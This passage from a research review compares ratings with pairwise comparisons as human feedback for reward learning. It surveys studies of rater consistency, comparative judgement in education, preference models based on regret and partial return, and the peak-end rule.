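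The problem doesn't discredit every result. Two studies of mathematics work used the same software with separate groups of judges and found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between the groups' scores, close to the reported reliabilities of around 0.9. The software's developers accepted the criticism, ran their own simulations, and recommended two changes. Items should be paired at least 1.5 units apart on the score scale, where the better one should win about 82 percent of the time, and the reliability figure should not be trusted until at least 15 rounds are complete. According to Kimbell, whose group helped create the method, Bramley considered these changes sensible but questioned whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairs give a secure result only a little more slowly.

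In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines. They conclude that scale separation reliability can stand in for agreement between judges, but that researchers should require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They also find that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

Reward-learning systems often choose their pairs adaptively too, although by different rules from the one in the portfolio trial. A developer can guard against this kind of inflation by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs, having separate people judge them, and using only those answers to measure agreement.

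### Marks analysed as if they were comparisons

Even an accurate reliability figure wouldn't show that comparing makes people better judges, because comparative judgement differs from ordinary marking in at least two other ways: several people judge each essay, and a statistical model combines their answers. Benton and Gallacher separated these effects using the same 150 essays. In the random-pair study, 16 examiners had compared the essays, with about 13 comparisons per essay. In an earlier study, 17 other examiners had each marked all 150 out of 40.

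For each comparison, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay one marker had scored higher, breaking ties at random. They fitted the same kind of model to these artificial comparisons, then measured how well each set of scores tracked the students' marks in English coursework and in a separate English literature qualification.

| Source of the scores | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
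|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 min | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, adjusted for each marker's use of the scale | 7 min | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 min | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 min | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 93.8 min | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 119 min | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The real comparisons clearly beat a single mark. But they did no better than artificial comparisons made from the same number of marks, and two adjusted marks matched them in less time. With fewer than 130 students, differences of a few hundredths mean little, so the formats probably performed equally well. Benton and Gallacher conclude that placing two essays side by side does not in itself improve judgment.

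The examiners who made the comparisons even had an advantage, since they had experience of marking this exam paper and the 17 markers had none. However, the marking times are less certain than the comparison times. Software recorded 3.5 minutes per comparison, while the 7 minutes per mark is an estimate based on a questionnaire. If marking took twice as long as estimated, it would no longer be more efficient.

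This result seems to contradict the crowd experiments, in which comparisons derived from ratings were worse than direct comparisons. Training may explain the difference. The essay markers were professionals who used a detailed marking scheme, while many of the crowd workers had to produce numbers in units they rarely use. If so, comparisons should help most when judges are untrained and the scale is unfamiliar, as is often the case when people judge an agent's behaviour.

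### A dispute over the psychological rationale

Advocates of comparative judgement usually argue that people are better at comparative than absolute judgement, and that the method captures the collective view of experts. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) argue that both rationales are incomplete and inconsistent, and that the literature treats the psychological basis superficially. They ask researchers to clarify their position and, if necessary, to make a stronger case with evidence from other fields.

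Their objections to the second reason are more specific. Studies differ in whom they count as an expert, and students sometimes produce scores similar to those of experts. Researchers also commonly remove judges whose answers don't fit the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an appeal to collective expertise, because the judges who remain are the ones who agree with each other.

Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement*, which they published on a university blog because the journal did not accept responses to its articles. They agree that nobody should assume the method is valid merely because experts use it, and say they never did. Their case rests on tests of the scores it produces:

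- Scores from comparisons had positive and often high correlations with scores from detailed marking schemes in mathematics and science.
- Secondary students' scores on open-ended mathematics tasks depended on their numeracy and not on how well they wrote. In primary schools, writing skill also affected the scores.
- People who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 gave unreliable answers, and their scores had only a modest correlation with those of mathematicians.

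The last finding casts doubt on the idea that anyone can compare. Even with two proofs side by side, people need knowledge of the subject to tell which is better, and the same presumably applies to two long answers from a language model.

The reply argues persuasively that scores from comparisons are valid, but it mostly does not answer the psychological criticism. Those scores can be valid without being more valid than scores from marks, and the two should correlate if both formats work. Only a study that gives both formats equal resources can test whether people judge better by comparing pairs, and Benton and Gallacher's study comes closest to this in education.

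### The results side by side

The table lists the direct contrasts between ratings and comparisons, all of which concern agreement or validity. None concerns repeat consistency, which is the most natural reading of Christiano and colleagues' claim about robot clips.

| Study | Items | Judges | Measure | Result | Sense of "reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 150 paintings | 15 experts, both formats | Kendall's W between experts' rankings | 0.795 for comparisons, 0.697 for ratings | Agreement |
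| Zhao and colleagues | 1,836 pairs of the same paintings | The same experts | Fleiss' kappa for single answers | 0.373 for comparisons, 0.306 for converted ratings | Agreement |
| Shah and colleagues | Five tasks with factual answers | 100 crowd workers per task | Wrong answers | 6–40% for comparisons, 17–46% for converted ratings | Validity |
| Shah and colleagues | Taglines and search results | 100 crowd workers per task | Disagreement between workers | 29% and 22% for comparisons, 31% and 27% for converted ratings | Agreement |
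| *Is It All Relative?* | People's performance, traits and attitudes | Raters in earlier studies | Validity of the ratings | Comparative ratings more valid | Validity |
| Benton and Gallacher | 150 essays | 16 examiners compared, 17 marked | Correlation with other English results | 0.57 and 0.61 for comparisons, 0.56 and 0.65 for converted marks | Validity |

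## Experiments in which people judged the behaviour of agents

Experiments in which people judged short clips of agents are the most relevant evidence for reward learning. A clip of a robot lasts only a second or two, and the viewer may never have seen that robot before, whereas a judge can look at a painting or an essay for as long as necessary. But few of these experiments collected both ratings and comparisons, and most were designed to show that a training method works, not to measure how reliable people's answers are.

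### Human answers and perfect answers

Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the reward model. They trained some agents on people's choices, which took 3 to 5 seconds each, and others on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Length of a clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
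| Human choices per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Training runs per task with human choices | 1 | 1 |
| Training runs per task with the program's choices | 5 | 3 |
| Value of the human choices | Between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient | Often similar to 40 percent fewer choices by the program |

"Half as efficient" means that 700 human choices trained an agent about as well as 350 perfect ones. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall: contractors may have made mistakes, disagreed with others labeling the same run, or worked at an uneven pace, so that too many answers came from narrow parts of the game. Only the first two concern the reliability of people's judgments, and the experiment did not separate them from the third.

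People did better than expected on two tasks. Contractors who judged Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their answers trained it significantly better than the program's did. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and their agent outperformed one trained directly on the score. Some of their answers were presumably wrong when measured by the score, yet they made better training data, so an agent's final performance is only a rough guide to how accurate the labelers were.

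Each human result also comes from a single training run, and these runs vary a lot by chance. One author supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks because time was short. Above all, nobody collected human ratings, so while the experiments show that people's comparisons are good enough to train an agent, ratings might have worked just as well.

### The test with exact scores

In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict those totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, the two formats often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. This experiment does not test the psychological claim, though it is easy to mistake for such a test.

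A program supplied both the totals and the comparisons without error, so human mistakes in scoring cannot explain the result. Exact totals also contain more information than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that the size of the rewards varies greatly on the robot tasks, which makes the totals hard to fit.

Suppose a robot falls over in one clip, shuffles in another and sprints in a third, with true total rewards of 1, 3 and 100. A reward model is trained to predict these totals by minimising squared error. If it predicts 110 for the sprint, the squared error is 100. If it predicts 3 for the fall and 1 for the shuffle, the squared error is only 4 + 4 = 8. Training therefore concentrates on the exact value of the sprint, although the agent first needs to learn that shuffling is better than falling. With the Bradley-Terry loss, overestimating the sprint adds almost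 nothing to the loss because the sprint still ranks above the other clips, while reversing the fall and the shuffle adds 2.1.

The Atari result fits this explanation. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively predicted only their sign, and the advantage of comparisons disappeared. Human ratings would also avoid much of the problem, because a person who scores video clips out of ten uses a limited range. The experiment gives designers a reason to be careful about fitting raw totals, but it does not test the claim about human consistency.

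### Clip length and the failure on Qbert

Some invented numbers show why longer clips are more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Suppose a viewer needs two seconds to get oriented and then one second for every second of footage:

| Length of each clip | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Footage judged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 1,636 | 5 minutes |
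| 1.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 720 | 36 minutes |
| 6 seconds | 14 seconds | 257 | 51 minutes |

Viewers spend nearly all their time getting oriented when clips are very short. Longer clips show them more footage, but each choice then covers more moments, and the reward model gets fewer choices for learning which moments mattered. Christiano and colleagues report that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single frames. Their formal test of single frames covered only the robot tasks and used answers from a program, so it measured the information in a clip, not how well viewers understood it. On Atari, they noticed that people often found longer clips easier to compare because the clips gave more context.

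The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. The agent trained on the program's answers learned slowly but eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the real score, so comparisons of these clips could teach the game. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. Bad luck could also explain the failure, since there was only one run with human answers.

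The instructions may have made matters worse, because they told Atari labelers to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. They also told labelers to treat a clip as "purely average play" if the agent had died before it began, which requires an idea of how good average play is. When two clips start from different situations, a comparison can depend on the same kind of absolute standard as a rating does.

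How accurately people compare clips depends heavily on what the clips contain. People found comparisons much easier in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), where seven users compared routes across a small grid of coloured squares and made close to optimal choices. The researchers had given the users the reward to apply, and the grid was much simpler than a video game.

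### People who tried both formats

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the same people train agents with both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Of the 20 participants, seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a robot to swim and six taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order with a break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, as in the 2017 experiments.

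To learn from ratings, the program rescales the predicted total for each clip to a number *R* between 0 and 1, then sets boundaries between the rating classes. If the person has called 60 of 100 clips bad, the boundary goes between the 60th and 61st lowest predictions. The probability that a clip belongs to a class with edges *L* and *U* is proportional to

exp(−k(R − L)(R − U))

where a larger *k* means less noise in the ratings. With two classes and a boundary *B* between them, this simplifies to

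P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve with the boundary in place of the second clip, as if the rater were comparing each clip with an imaginary borderline one. If *k* is 10 and the boundary is 0.5, a clip at 0.8 has a 95 percent chance of being called good. The rater has to keep the boundary steady from memory, which the laboratory studies of tones suggest is difficult.

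Agents trained on ratings nevertheless did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. On the cheetah task the averages were similar, although one participant's ratings produced an agent that finished below −10, when most runs ended above 20. White and colleagues also show that ratings did better among the three most successful participants on each of the two scored tasks, but this is weak evidence because the three were picked out of seven after the results were known. For the backflip, which has no score, the researchers watched the best video from each format and judged the one from ratings closer to what they wanted.

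Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so people got through more clips when comparing, at 17.4 a minute. A good-or-bad rating and a choice between two clips each carry at most one bit of information, so the advantage of ratings in this study was that people could give more of them. The difference in speed was largest for the cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because many of the pairs looked very similar.

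In questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they did the task better with ratings. They liked the two formats equally, though, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge. These answers contradict the usual assumption that comparing is easier than rating, at least when the only ratings are "good" and "bad". Finer scales may be harder to use. When one of the researchers rated cheetah clips on scales of two to eight classes, agents trained on ratings with three to seven classes performed better than those trained on ratings with two or eight.

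The study can't show which format people used more consistently, because each participant trained a separate agent with each format and the two sets of clips were therefore different. White and colleagues left measuring consistency to future work.

### The same ratings with a different fit

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a successor to this method and shows how much the results depend on how a program uses people's ratings. Of the eight people who gave ratings, seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that should move to a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot. The researchers sampled 100 ratings per person for each task and used them to train reward models in two ways.

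The 2023 method pulls the predicted totals of all the clips in a class towards the middle of that class, even if some of them are much better than others. The new method, called R4, uses only the order of the classes:

1. It draws one clip from each class.
2. It ranks these clips by their predicted totals, with a smooth version of ranking that allows gradual corrections.
3. It penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating.

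If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. R4 doesn't need boundaries between the classes.

Hopper agents reached an average final score of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. On Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, the averages were −27.7 and −44.6. Changing how the reward was fitted to the same human answers therefore almost doubled the Hopper score. This weakens any conclusion about people from the 2023 study, which also used different fitting methods for ratings and comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, but programs supplied all the answers in that test. They also treated one rating and one comparison as equal effort, although a comparison requires watching two clips.

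Participants could choose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. If they saw a clip worse than any before it, they could extend the scale downwards. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people notice qualities the score doesn't measure, which is plausible because the instructions for Reacher called for slow, controlled movement. But a rater whose standards drifted during the session would produce the same pattern. Showing some clips twice would help to distinguish these explanations.

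Participants found rating easy, scoring the overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They made no comparisons, which they might have found just as easy.

The researchers also found that 50-step clips of Hopper were too short for a person to judge, so they allowed up to 200 steps. They noted that much longer clips are harder for a reward model to learn from.

### Judgments checked against a known score

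Two recent studies show how often judgments of behaviour match a score that the judges can't see. One tested comparisons and the other ratings.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared the behaviour of a simulated robot. Their answers contradicted the true reward 12.8 percent of the time when they compared ordinary pairs, and 10.8 percent of the time when they used an interface for comparing groups of clips. All but one of the experts also gave more answers per session with the group interface.

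*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports ratings of 214 clips from 17 tasks for how fully the agent had completed its task. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benchmark scores. If both followed bell curves, the ratings would put about 18 percent of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order. That is somewhat worse than 12.8 percent, but the two studies used different tasks, judges and pairs, so the difference is weak evidence about the formats. People can clearly give valid ratings of behaviour without a second clip for comparison.

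How well ratings matched scores varied sharply between groups of tasks. When a robot arm assisted a person, raters were too generous. They could see the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for them to tell whether the tool touched its target. A second clip from the same distance would not have helped. On humanoid robot tasks, raters were stricter than the benchmark, which gave high scores to upright, forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. For these tasks, the score may be a worse measure of what a designer wants than the ratings are.

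### Whether people repeat their choices

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) directly measured how consistently people judged repeated comparisons. They first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Some participants changed their standards as they saw new kinds of behaviour. One missed a small collision between the can and the table, and another called the work "incredibly tedious".

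The researchers then built a labeling system to help with these problems. It marks key moments in each video, such as collisions, and lets the viewer replay them. It also points out where a movement is unusual, for example in its speed or path length. In the main experiment, 21 people used this system and 21 others used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them a second time.

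| | Plain interface | Interface with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer the second time | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in confidence and effort were not. If each pair has a usual answer, and people depart from it at random and equally often on every pair, then a repeat rate of 79 percent means that they give the usual answer 88 percent of the time, and a rate of 89 percent means 94 percent. The improved system would then have halved the share of stray answers. It also made labeling 39 percent slower, so a project with a fixed budget would get fewer answers.

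The cues may not explain all of the improvement, because the new system also changed the order of the pairs, starting with trajectories that differed clearly. After each repeated pair, it praised people who had given the same answer and suggested a break to those who had not. Participants could have learned to remember their choices, and the system may have repeated easier pairs. All the repeats took place within one session, so the figures don't show whether people would make the same choices a week later. There was also no right answer to check against, so the figures don't measure validity.

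A simpler way to help labelers is to ask them for a reason. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compared two videos of robots attempting the same task from the same starting conditions, then explained their choice in writing. The researchers found that requiring an explanation made the answers more accurate. Like the extra cues, writing an explanation takes more of the labeler's time.

Labelers are poor judges of their own reliability. People using the plain interface felt almost as confident as those given the cues, but contradicted themselves about twice as often. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ratings that people marked as high-confidence were slightly closer to the benchmark, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. A project therefore has to repeat some questions to measure how consistent its labelers are.

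### The burden of comparing every pair

For some people, the number of questions matters more than the difficulty of each one. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis who watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. The researchers wanted to find out how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Every participant tried three methods, in varying order:

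| Method | What the participant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose the robot's settings directly for seven situations | Finished in 4 min 10 s on average |
| Spoken or written feedback | Watched the task and commented freely | Finished in 6 min 16 s on average |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of configurations | About 41 of 153 completed when time ran out at 30 min |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, roughly ten times as long as in the 2017 experiments. At that rate, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants also reported a higher workload on every measure for comparisons than for free feedback.

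This is strong evidence against asking people with severe motor impairments to compare every possible pair, but reward-learning systems almost never do that. Comparing every pair of 18 options takes 153 comparisons, while a knockout tournament would find the favourite in 17, which would take about 12 minutes at the same pace. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that choose the most informative pairs are too demanding for these users, but they did not test any such method.

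The researchers wanted people to compare every pair because a person's preferences may not form a consistent order. In their example, a user prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them. These preferences aren't circular, since a single score for each complete configuration can represent them, so they don't require every pair to be compared.

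In the questionnaire, participants picked the settings they wanted and did not rate the videos. This works when a robot has three settings with names that everyone understands, but a backflip cannot be specified this way. The study shows the burden each method placed on the user, but not which method led to the best robot behaviour, because the comparisons were incomplete.

### The experiment that is still missing

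A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that had the same people both rate and compare the same trajectories and then measured how often they gave the same answers again. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says that comparisons are widely used because "it is assumed" that people find them easier than absolute scores.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides the closest recent evidence on scores. In this study, 50 people gave continuous feedback while an agent acted, and nearly identical behaviour often received very different values at different times. But scoring an agent in real time is harder than rating a finished clip, and the participants did not compare the same behaviour in pairs.

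One reason for the gap is that researchers often test their methods without outside participants. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the new algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than the authors. Another reason is that human studies often use demonstrations as the alternative to comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people trained a robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the second method, but they did not find that method significantly easier to use. Several complained that the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison.

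The missing experiment could be small, since the can-moving study needed only 30 trajectories and 42 people. Its results would need careful scoring, though, because the percentage of repeated answers can't be compared directly between the two formats. A rater who ignores the clips and calls 90 percent of them bad at random will repeat the same rating 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). That is higher than the 79 percent for comparisons with the plain interface, even though the ratings contain no information about the clips.

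A fairer method would measure consistency in both formats by how people ordered the clips. The same people would rate every clip and compare a fixed set of pairs, then do both again a week later. For each pair, the researchers would check whether the person reversed the order, either by choosing the other clip or by giving it the higher rating. They would count ties separately, since a coarse scale produces many of them, and report how long each format took. If they used tasks with a known score, they could also check whether the more consistent format was more accurate.

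## Studies of what people look at when they compare two trajectories

A reward model could learn the wrong goal even if every labeler gave the same answer every time. Fitting the model requires an assumption about which property of a clip people respond to. If they respond to a different one, the reward estimated from their answers is wrong, and collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

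### The car and the wall

Researchers usually assume that people respond to partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate a problem with this assumption using two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad happens within it, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second.

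They propose that people respond to regret instead. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward the agent could still collect from the situation at the start or end of the clip. Suppose a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 100 and nothing else matters:

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
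|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 73 percent chance that people will prefer the first clip, but with regret it predicts that they will almost certainly prefer the second. If people do choose the escape, a program that learns from partial return will raise the reward for scraping a wall.

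The two models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore compares whole trajectories with the same start and end, although this makes it harder to work out which steps mattered. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people's answers are harder to interpret when the clips start in different situations.

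The regret model depends on viewers recognising good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will do this less well in areas they know little about.

### The delivery-driving study

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out which model describes people better. A van moves one square at a time across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Bad driving is easy to spot, but the best move often isn't, so the game is a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

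Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After exclusions, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained. The last column of the table converts each model's average loss on unseen answers into the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to those answers.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
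|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model improved on guessing by almost twice as much as the partial return model did, but neither predicted individual answers well. Ties account for some of the loss, because even a perfectly predicted tie has a loss of 0.69.

In a second, more direct test, Knox and colleagues took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people also cared about how much each clip improved or worsened the van's prospects. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both suitable groups of pairs. People who responded only to partial return would have shown no such pattern.

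The choice of model also affected how well the van drove. Knox and colleagues divided the comparisons into training sets of various sizes and used both models to learn a reward function from each set. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model had the higher average score in almost every set. In this game, the main disadvantage of the less accurate model was that it needed more data to produce near-optimal driving reliably.

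However, that result makes partial return look better than it otherwise would, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, the vans trained using partial return drove worse than a van that moved at random.

An important limit of the study is that participants already knew the reward. It shows how people turn known values into choices, but not what they value when nobody has told them. Someone judging a backflip hasn't been given these values and may not know what the robot should do next, so regret could describe that person's choices less well. On the other hand, learning the values in dollars may have encouraged participants to add up the amounts in each clip, which would have favoured partial return.

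### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why programs built on partial return work as well as they do, even if people respond to regret. Such a program fits one number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. When the choices depend on regret, these numbers are estimates of each action's advantage, which measures how the action compares with the best one available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

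In the earlier example, the agent loses 1 point on every step until it reaches a goal. A step towards the goal and a step away from it both have a reward of −1, but their advantages are 0 and −2, because a step away wastes one move and takes another to undo.

Knox and colleagues prove that treating these advantages as rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, provided the advantages are exact. The highest total an agent can then get from any situation is 0, and it gets this only by always taking a best action. Exact advantages are also easier to learn from than the true reward, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good. Using them as rewards is a form of potential shaping, with V as the potential.

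A learned estimate contains errors, though, and these can do harm when the best action in some situation doesn't score exactly 0. The consequences depend on loops, in which the agent returns to where it started. Suppose the fit adds the same amount to every number, an error that comparisons of equally long clips can't detect:

| Amount added | Step towards the goal | Step away | Total for one step each way | Behaviour |
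|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Paces back and forth forever |

The mistake is harmless in this example until the agent can gain net reward by repeating a loop. A simpler method avoids the problem by skipping reinforcement learning and having the agent pick the action with the highest learned number in each situation. Adding a constant to every number doesn't change which one is highest.

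Advantages are still a poor substitute for rewards if the environment changes. A step to the left may have a high advantage only because the goal is on the left. If the designer moves the goal to the right, the old advantages will lead the agent away from it, but a reward for reaching the goal will remain correct.

### Getting people to fit the model

A designer can also keep the model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

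- **Showing the quantity.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Each group had 39 to 43 people.
- **Training the rater.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it and received feedback. The question then asked which path had the higher value. Each group had 10 people.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had 9 people.

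In a fourth experiment, people received training on the delivery game and then judged a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target quantity.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
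| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups' answers matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments, which supports the 2022 finding. However, the same research group ran both studies, with similar games and instructions.

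Showing people the quantity had the largest effect for both targets, partial return and regret, when they stayed with the delivery game. It isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate a clip's regret would already know the reward function. Training is practical, but in the new game it shifted people's answers towards partial return and not towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. Another possible reason is that the control group's answers already matched regret 73 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement. Even so, rewards learned from the regret-trained group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour in the new game more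 often than rewards learned from the control group's.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and it moved answers about 10 percentage points towards partial return, with no clear effect on how well they matched regret. A further test added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result. In that test, the match with regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 percent when the question was about decision-making, but the difference was not statistically significant.

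The results of the smaller experiments call for some caution. Each group in the rewording experiment gave about 440 answers but had only nine people, and the significance tests treat the answers as independent, although one person's answers tend to be similar. The researchers also excluded 33 of that experiment's 60 participants. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

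People trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. These raters also had doubts about the rule they had learned, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among people trained on regret. Training can therefore make answers easier to model but less faithful to the rater's own judgment.

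In the 2017 experiments, contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen". This instruction resembles the question that moved people's choices towards partial return, so the contractors may have followed the assumed model more closely than people who simply say which clip they prefer.

The issue doesn't arise in most language model training, because a whole response usually counts as one step and the models of human preference then make much the same predictions. The distinction will matter more if developers start asking people to compare long conversations or extended work by an agent. For example, a clarifying question may achieve little by itself but lead to a much better answer later.

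### Peaks, endings and duration

Partial return and regret both add up a value for every step. Research on how people remember experiences gives another reason to doubt that they judge this way. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 picked the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

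Kahneman and colleagues explain this with what is now called the peak-end rule: people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. The results fit this explanation. Of the 21 students who felt clear relief as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so the two trials had similar peaks and endings for them, and they split almost evenly.

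An earlier experiment used invented records of someone else's discomfort, with one rating every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4:

| Series | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 |

People also tend to give little weight to how long an experience lasted, which is called duration neglect. In a study of colonoscopies that took between 4 and 69 minutes, the length of the procedure had no significant effect on how patients rated it afterwards. The doctors and nurses also judged each patient's discomfort mainly by its worst and final moments. Their task was closer to a labeler's than the patients' was, because they were judging an episode they had watched.

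People may neglect duration even when asked for relative judgments. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had 32 people rate pleasant and unpleasant film clips and another 96 rank them. The length of the clips had little effect on either the ratings or the rankings. The cold-water students also chose directly between two experiences.

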